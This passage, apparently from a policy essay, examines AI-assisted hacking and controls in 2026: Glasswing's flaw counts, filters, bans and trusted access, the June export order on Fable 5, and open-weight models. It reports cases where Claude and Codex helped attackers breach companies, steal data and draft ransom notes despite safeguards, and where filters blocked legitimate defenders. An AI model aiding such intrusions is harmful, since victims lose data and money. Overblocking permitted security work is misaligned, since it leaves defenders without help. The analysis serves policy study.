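Garrity, who has tracked the project since April, published a harsher assessment in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list, 15 more than in September. The dashboard shows more progress, with patches rising from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The two totals should be closer. Anthropic withholds details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. It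 had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism.

Some of Garrity's other objections are less convincing. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months, and Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase is evidence of poor bookkeeping rather than of discoveries by others.

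Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because curl rejected so many reports. The two results may be compatible. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to a real problem, though only five were security flaws by the maintainers' standard. Anthropic's figure includes flaws that a maintainer may decline to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. It is therefore a fair measure of how often the model finds real problems, but it doesn't reliably show how much danger the project has removed.

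Attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic. Garrity reads this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the project's purpose.

Partners' results are the hardest to check. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own open-source scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity, a figure based on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The totals don't show how many flaws have been fixed, and the public list covers only open-source findings. Schneier's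 objection therefore still applies to about 96% of the flaws that Anthropic has announced. The partners could answer it by publishing how many flaws they have fixed and how long that took, without describing any that remain open.

### What reaches a school

Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, so a school benefits mostly by using that software. This can work very well. If the school's computers run Firefox and update it automatically, Mozilla's 271 fixes arrive without any work by the technician. The school doesn't need access to Mythos or even need to know that the flaws existed.

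Other fixes take more steps to reach the devices that need them. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, open-source security software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it. But if a school's old camera contained wolfSSL, the manufacturer would have to put the new version into an update and somebody would have to install that update, and neither step is certain.

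Publishing a flaw can leave the users who are slowest to update worse off, because attackers can learn from the notice where to look, as they did from the cPanel patch. One of the two flaws that attackers have used was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and it let anybody read a site's database without logging in. A site whose owner never updates it may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

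Obscure software gets less attention. OSS Scanner accepts established projects that many users or other programs depend on. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but a timetabling program used by 200 schools would probably not qualify, and such programs become more attractive to criminals as attacks get cheaper. The maker of the timetabling program could scan the code with a publicly available model if it has someone to deal with the results.

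Glasswing also addresses only flaws in code. It would not have stopped the PowerSchool theft, in which the thief had a working password. Anthropic advises organisations that run networks to install patches faster and to use familiar measures such as a second login step, safer default settings and thorough logs. These measures protect a network even when a patch arrives late.

The fixes may be needed soon, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. At the beginning of December 2026, the early end of that range, maintainers were still working through the thousands of reports they had received, and Anthropic had more than 30,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm had reviewed.

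## Refusals, account bans and identity checks at AI companies

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 came with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. When a request looks dangerous, Anthropic can block it and have a weaker model answer instead. Under Glasswing, Anthropic had tried to prevent misuse by limiting access to a short list of partners. Anyone with an account could use Fable 5, so Anthropic had to rely on the safeguards instead.

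### What each control can detect

AI companies use several controls together. Anthropic says its controls include writing policies, influencing model training, testing for harmful outputs and enforcing the policies in real time. The table lists additional controls on accounts and identities.

| Control | What it does | What the company can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Forbid attacks and give grounds for a ban | Nothing by themselves | Anyone willing to break them |
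| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The current conversation | What the user does elsewhere |
| Filters | Scan requests and answers, and block some | The text of the exchange | Whether the target's owner agreed |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns in an account's activity | Many sessions together | Work done with another company's model |
| Account bans | End access through an account | Which account broke the rules | The same person with a new account |
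| Identity checks | Link an account to a person or organisation | Documents and registration details | A thief using a verified account |
| Trusted access | Relaxes filters for approved security workers | The applicant's stated work and later use | An approved user who abuses it |

None of these controls reliably shows whether someone has permission to break into a system. Companies often pay for a penetration test, an attack that the target's owner has agreed to. The tester looks for exposed servers, exploits a flaw and copies some data to prove that the attack worked, much as a criminal would. The tester has a contract, but it is not shown to the model, and a criminal can claim to have one.

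Honest security workers also greatly outnumber criminals. Suppose a model handles 100,000 security-related sessions, of which 100 belong to criminals, and a filter blocks 90% of the criminal sessions and 5% of the honest ones. The filter then blocks 90 criminal sessions and almost 5,000 honest ones, or about 55 honest sessions for each criminal one. A stricter filter would catch more criminals but might raise this ratio.

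Monitoring an account can be more accurate than judging a single request, because evidence accumulates during an attack. A request to scan one server is ambiguous. If the same account then copies data from several unrelated companies and drafts a ransom note, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely, but by then the attacker may already have the data.

### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's program for having a model write and run code, to steal data and demand money for it. The attacks hit at least 17 organisations in July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) lists healthcare, emergency services, government and religious institutions among the victims.

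Claude helped find ways in, collect passwords and copy data. It also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each a tailored ransom note. According to the Japan Times (2025), the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The attacker threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them, much as Carlini and colleagues had predicted.

Anthropic detected the operation and banned the accounts involved. It also tightened its filters and built a custom detection tool, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*. These measures came too late for the 17 victims. They may have protected other organisations, but nobody knows how many more the criminal would have attacked or whether the attacks continued with another model.

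### Fourteen companies and ten flags

A second case is better documented because the attacker left the records on a server they had broken into. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how the server's owner discovered the break-in, copied the attacker's files and gave them to the researchers. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

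In those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, so fewer than 1% of the sessions led to a flag. The models mostly accepted the attacker's account of what the work was for, and the flags only delayed the attacker. Most of the flags came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The logs don't show whether the attacker made any money from it.

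Uren thinks the case shows that nobody can distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate work without more context. That is right for most single requests, but here the logs contained a good deal of context. The attacker had Claude estimate how much money the stolen data could bring in and rank the victims accordingly. That and the number of companies attacked should have been enough for a human reviewer to question the account. The session logs record only the blocks that the attacker saw, so they don't show whether either AI company's monitoring detected anything afterwards.

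The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at least a generation old when OALABS published its report in June 2026. By then, Anthropic had added filters that scan each request as it arrives, starting with Opus 4.7 in April, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The rate of ten flags in 1,000 sessions may therefore be a poor estimate of what current safeguards would catch.

The problem seems to go beyond one lucky attacker. Cisco's security researchers studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that attackers of all skill levels easily got past safeguards, mostly on closed models. The sample probably exaggerates how much criminals prefer closed models, because many of the logs came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which normally run closed models. It also leaves out attackers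 who deleted their prompt histories.

The OALABS case also exposes a weakness in identity checks. The attacker used a software developer's installation of Claude rather than opening an account. The developer was running it on a rented server, which the attacker broke into on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later the attacker copied the whole installation to another machine, and for a time both the attacker and the developer were using Claude. An identity check would have confirmed the developer's identity and let the attacker continue, while a ban would have cut off both.

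### Evidence, costs and faster updates

Still, one advantage of these controls over hardening is that a company can see an attack from the attacker's side. Anthropic's threat report for September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an espionage operation that the company links to Russia. The operators used Claude to run phishing campaigns and to rebuild their malware whenever security products detected it. Their activity revealed more than 20 targets, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers, as well as break-ins at three companies that run hotel WiFi. A victim that found the malware on one laptop could not have learned most of this. Anthropic says it shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

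Attackers' own machines can provide evidence too. Cisco Talos, which conducted the study of exposed logs, notes that programs using hosted models leave a record of prompts. An agent running an open-weight model may leave similar files, but no AI company has a second copy. The attacker in the OALABS case also revealed their full name by editing a CV on the compromised server, a mistake that not every attacker will make.

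Bans also make attacks more expensive, especially if the bans come quickly. In the earlier clinic example, an attempt brings in $100 on average and costs $50 with help from an AI model. Suppose each ban costs the attacker $500 in lost time and a replacement account. A ban after every 20 attempts adds $25 to the cost of each attempt, which leaves an average profit of $25, while a ban after every five adds $100 and turns that profit into an average loss of $50.

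Many attacks happen too fast for a ban to save the first victim. Anthropic's September report covers several criminals whom the company suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an attacker stole a victim's AI access key, a code that lets programs use a model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If that key had expired after seven days, the thief would have lost at least two of the three weeks, unless they could get another key.

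A company can also improve its safeguards after each incident and apply the change to every user at once, while a software patch works only where somebody has installed it. This is a strong argument for company controls when the attacker depends on a closed model.

But each company sees only part of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. One company might see only harmless-looking code while another sees only a polite email. Sharing information about accounts helps, but usually only after one company has become suspicious.

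### Counting bans

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic 2026), a more than sixteenfold increase in a year.

Anthropic bans accounts for any serious breach of its policies, including use from countries it doesn't serve, and one person can open many accounts. More customers or better detection of fake accounts would raise the number of bans even if the number of hackers stayed the same, so the increase in bans doesn't show that attacks rose or that Anthropic prevented more of them.

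Far fewer accounts seem to have been banned for hacking. In June, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 banned accounts linked to AI-assisted attacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to write malware, and 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Even if Anthropic analysed only one in ten of the accounts it banned for hacking, such bans would be well under 1% of the total.

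OpenAI counts networks of accounts, which is closer to counting operations. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month (OpenAI, 2025). These were used for scams and covert propaganda as well as hacking.

Appeals give only a rough measure of how many bans were mistaken. Of the 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, users appealed about 35,000, and Anthropic reversed 1,000 of those (Anthropic, 2025). A reversal rate of 3% could mean that the company makes few mistakes or that it rarely admits them, and some people with a good case will have opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

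For each attack they discover, companies could publish the time between the first malicious session and the ban, and the number of victims before and after the company first became suspicious. If these figures fell from year to year, that would be better evidence of progress than a large number of bans.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Because filters can't detect whether a user has permission, companies have started checking users in advance. This approach, called trusted access, is a form of "differential access", the idea that defenders should get capable AI sooner, or with fewer limits, than potential attackers. OpenAI said in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

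OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and offers two tiers. Anthropic's programme has three, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
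| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Penetration tests and research on exploiting flaws | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, plus specialised hacking models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Recent Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration tests and writing code that exploits flaws | The same |
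| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | The same |

Blue users generally get standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic offers Mythos in every tier but varies what the model will do by tier. Even independent researchers can apply to use Mythos through Defense Access, whereas only about 50 organisations had access in April. Project Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier.

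In November, Anthropic released its latest model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Security teams apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers apply through a separate program. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards.

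The split lets Anthropic sell its best model widely without giving everyone its hacking abilities. It also makes the restriction depend more on the filters. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a criminal had to steal the model or a partner's access to use it. Now, a criminal who got past Fable's safeguards would have much of what Mythos users have.

Anthropic's September report found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, although criminals and spies had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the safeguards on Fable work. The report covers cases up to August, and Fable only went on sale in June, so criminals had little time to use it and Anthropic had little time to catch them. The attackers in the report also did a lot of damage with weaker models, so they may not have needed a better one.

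Stolen accounts also threaten trusted access, and both companies are tightening their security requirements for members. OpenAI says individuals who join Daybreak have to register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require every member to use a second login step that resists phishing, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. These hardening measures protect an access restriction. They should make verified accounts much harder to take over, though they can't stop an approved employee from misusing one. OpenAI tells applicants in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a Japanese version of its application form, that it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

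### When safeguards block defenders

While investigating the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face sent evidence of the attack to hosted models for analysis. The safeguards blocked it because it contained large amounts of real attack code. The investigators then used an open-weight model on their own machines, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. A small clinic probably couldn't have set up its own model in the middle of an attack.

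Claude's safeguards, which had failed to stop the attack, also blocked the OALABS researchers several times while they were building a tool to read the attacker's logs. One of the researchers argued against stricter filters, saying that they would hinder legitimate testers and that even people may be unable to tell testers' work from attackers' work.

Trusted access can considerably reduce the number of honest sessions blocked. In the earlier example, a filter stopped 90 criminal sessions and almost 5,000 honest ones. Suppose approved users account for 80% of those honest sessions and the filter no longer blocks them. About 1,000 honest sessions remain blocked. If one in 20 of the criminal sessions that the filter used to stop now gets through on approved accounts, the filter still stops about 86. It then blocks about 12 honest sessions for each criminal one, down from 55. A disproportionate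 share of the honest sessions still blocked probably comes from small organisations that never applied for access.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa describes asking Claude Code to explain a piece of malware, being blocked, and receiving approval about three hours after applying. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is still a long time for an organisation whose files a criminal is encrypting. Anyone who expects to need access should therefore apply before an attack.

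It is also unclear how often the safeguards interrupt ordinary security work. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 hands requests to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. If only 5% of sessions involved security, the safeguards could interrupt nearly all of those sessions without exceeding that figure.

According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), defenders that won't qualify include organisations whose identity or work the company can't confirm, and those in places where somebody might divert the model's abilities or a government might force them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier. These precautions are sensible,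 but they can exclude an honest hospital because of the country it is in.

### Identity documents and stored prompts

Anthropic asks applicants for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and keeps the images. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic staff can view the records when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic doesn't copy the images or use the data to train models. That limits what Anthropic holds, but users also have to trust Persona. Biometric Update reports that Discord, a messaging service, dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks and apologised for not explaining its tests to users.

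Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the verification programme with the American laws that require banks to know their customers. The comparison explains why a company might want a verified name behind every request for hacking tools. But the government writes the rules for banks, while Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves whom to trust and can withdraw access.

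Users' prompts may be more sensitive than the ID they submit. Anthropic stores what Mythos users send for 30 days by default, and its staff may review activity that automated checks have flagged. A technician who asks about a school's weaknesses may be sending Anthropic a list of unfixed security flaws, along with server logs that could contain pupils' names. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in their own cloud storage, and it exempts some customers from retention altogether. A school is less likely than a large company to have the staff to set up either arrangement.

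### Could a school enrol?

A school could probably get access at the lowest level. Anthropic accepts applications from companies, nonprofits, universities and other organisations, and Defense Access covers employees who regularly do security work. The school would need a paid plan, its registration details, ID for the person applying and the required login security. The technician at the invented school could gather all of this in a day or two, though Anthropic might not approve the application.

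If the school chooses Anthropic's Team plan, the relaxed safeguards apply to every user, and the school can't limit them to the technician. If the finance officer also has an account and falls for another phishing email, the attacker may get a Claude account with fewer restrictions than an ordinary one. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator can choose which users get the relaxed safeguards.

Most schools cannot get Red Team Access, because an in-house team must prove it has an established security programme and qualified testers. A school that wants a penetration test would have to hire a firm. A small firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work.

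But the hypothetical school would gain little from any of these tiers. An ordinary model can already help a technician identify missing updates or understand a security alert. The patch that would have stopped the attack was already available. Anthropic will soon require a phishing-resistant login for enrolment, and if the technician extended it to all staff accounts, it would help the school more than the model would.

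An outside IT provider could make better use of trusted access, because Anthropic lets approved firms use its models on behalf of customers after a separate review. The firm's staff run the model, and the school receives a finished report or repaired code. Ordinary Daybreak access doesn't allow work for customers, so OpenAI directs such firms to a partner programme. Anthropic also announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it was working with security firms to build the model into products that defenders already use. A school that buys one of those products wouldn't have to apply for access, but somebody would still have to install the patches the product recommends.

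## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners were using it for defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) describes the order as the US government's first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

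### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing that expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). This was part of the reason the export order was a surprise.

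On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials and Anthropic argued by phone the next day, and at 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by midnight.

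On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Other models stayed available throughout. Some organisations, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, also kept access to Mythos Preview, the model from April, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

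| Model | Before the order | From 12 June | From 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone with an account | No customers | No customers until 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | A few Glasswing partners | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | At least some of them | No reported change |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account |

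### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reason for the order in his letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest explanation in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had got past Fable 5's safeguards, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the export controls "a last resort".

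The administration did not restrict other companies' models because, an official said, none exceeded the level that Mythos had reached. Test results support the claim that Mythos was ahead. On one government test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). It also completed an average of 22 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 16 for the older Opus 4.6, though nobody was defending the test network. The government therefore had good reason to care whether Fable 5's safeguards worked.

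The two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had reached any of those advanced abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow gap that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

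Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, also thought they concerned defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic's filter settings help explain the dispute. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only harmless material. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got into this margin but no further. That is plausible, but officials could also see the model answering requests that Anthropic had meant to block, and they needed considerable technical detail to judge whether this mattered.

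The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It isn't clear what evidence the White House had, and Anthropic says officials never raised the suspicion in talks about the order. If the suspicion was right, it was a better reason for restricting foreigners than the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, which an American criminal could have used just as well.

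Anthropic objected that no company can make its safeguards perfect, and that the same standard would therefore stop nearly all new model releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

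The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

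It is doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When somebody in Paris uses Fable 5, a question goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to restrict it.

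Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access gives away the technology little by little through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because, under existing rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program.

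In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's position more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer about a cyberweapon might qualify. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

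Another problem is that the rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to, for example, a Canadian accountant. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence supported the decision and whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Five days later, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

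### What attackers and defenders lost

Attackers probably lost little from the order. Fable 5 had been available to them for only three days, and its safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, which attackers could still use directly. Anthropic's September report on misuse also included no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos.

For 18 days, attackers could not look for a more serious gap in the safeguards. Anthropic used that time to train a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It could have trained the filter with the model still on sale. But if Sacks is right that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, the order did improve the safeguards.

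Defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks, and partners outside the United States waited longer. The EU agency ENISA learned that it would no longer get the access it had been negotiating. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, argues in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that cutting off allies also harms Americans, because a successful attack on large European banks would hurt the American banks that deal with them.

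Defenders who had only Fable 5 lost less, since its safeguards already blocked much of their security work. They may notice the new filter more, because it blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who organised a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders signed, feared greater long-term harm. If the government punishes companies whose models can find flaws, developers may remove abilities that defenders need.

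No published measurement of attacks or defensive work seems to cover the 18 days, so the order's effect is unknown. The Glasswing dashboard implies about 150 reports a week for open-source software, so stopping them all for 18 days would have delayed roughly 390. But maintainers had a backlog of about 1,500 flaws, so they would still have had enough to work on. A company that repairs its own code quickly could have been set back more.

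The order was also badly targeted. A shutdown for all users blocks misuse and legitimate use equally, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. Such a restriction is worthwhile only if the misuse it prevents would do more harm than the legitimate use it blocks would do good. One disastrous attack could outweigh a lot of legitimate use, but the public evidence doesn't suggest that Fable 5 was about to be used for one. The list of 26 June was more precise, though it left out foreign defenders.

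R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints that officials can monitor. That is a fair warning about software in general, but a closed model has a chokepoint in the servers that run it, and this shutdown took only hours. The hard part was separating dangerous users from everyone else, and nationality was a poor way to do it.

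### Small firms and frontier models

Many small firms would have had little use for Mythos even without the order. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that high prices and changing access rules already make it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced models consistently. The specialists Axios interviewed thought such firms should focus on basic security, such as controlling access and fixing known flaws.

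Some of these specialists work for companies that sell security services, but Verizon's figures support their view. Only about a quarter of the incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a flaw in a system. A model that found every flaw could therefore have helped with those incidents at most, and only if somebody had then written and installed the patches.

Firms that write their own software can start with cheaper models. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, told Axios that several models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos. The security company Aisle, which combines different models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. This shows that the search for flaws can continue without Mythos. But curl is a single program that many people had already searched, so the result doesn't establish that Aisle's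 system is better in general.

A small firm depends on its suppliers for patches, so it can still suffer if they lose access to a good model. But Ji and Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that many of the most urgent fixes have nothing to do with AI. They want the government to measure how exposed organisations are, test how systems hold up under attack and shorten recovery times. A clinic that has never tried to restore its backup would benefit more from a recovery test than from access to Fable 5.

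### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies that the government had approved.

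The request was made for security reasons similar to those behind the Anthropic order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes the strongest version as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI agreed to the preview but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from defenders. After further government testing, OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

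A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted." That matches the executive order of 2 June. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best model off the market, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

As a safety measure, the preview was still better designed than the Anthropic order. No customer relied on GPT-5.6 yet, so nobody lost a working tool, and some companies could use it before potential attackers could. But the preview included only 20 companies, too few to help most defenders directly.

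### Proposals for a power to block releases

Days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for the government to have "the power to block or deter deployment" of a model when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set standards and a process if the government switches models on and off.

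A law of this kind would need a way to judge how serious a gap in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much the gap adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same. The companies shouldn't score their own models, though, since they lose money when a model is withdrawn.

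The proposals became more specific in the autumn. In October, The Next Web reported on a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training.

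Under the court test in Anthropic's bill, the government would probably have lost in June on the evidence now public, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. But if Amazon had found something much worse, attackers might have used it before a judge could rule. A law could deal with both cases by letting officials suspend a model for a few days on early evidence, then requiring them to convince a court before extending the suspension.

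## Open-weight models and how long a restriction lasts

The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 switched off within hours because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It couldn't have done the same to an open-weight model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Restricting closed models therefore keeps an ability from attackers only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. In 2026, that delay was four to seven months by most measurements.

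### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban users, filter their requests or look for suspicious patterns, because the model runs on other people's machines. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards this way by accident. Licences don't help much either. Meta's forbade military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

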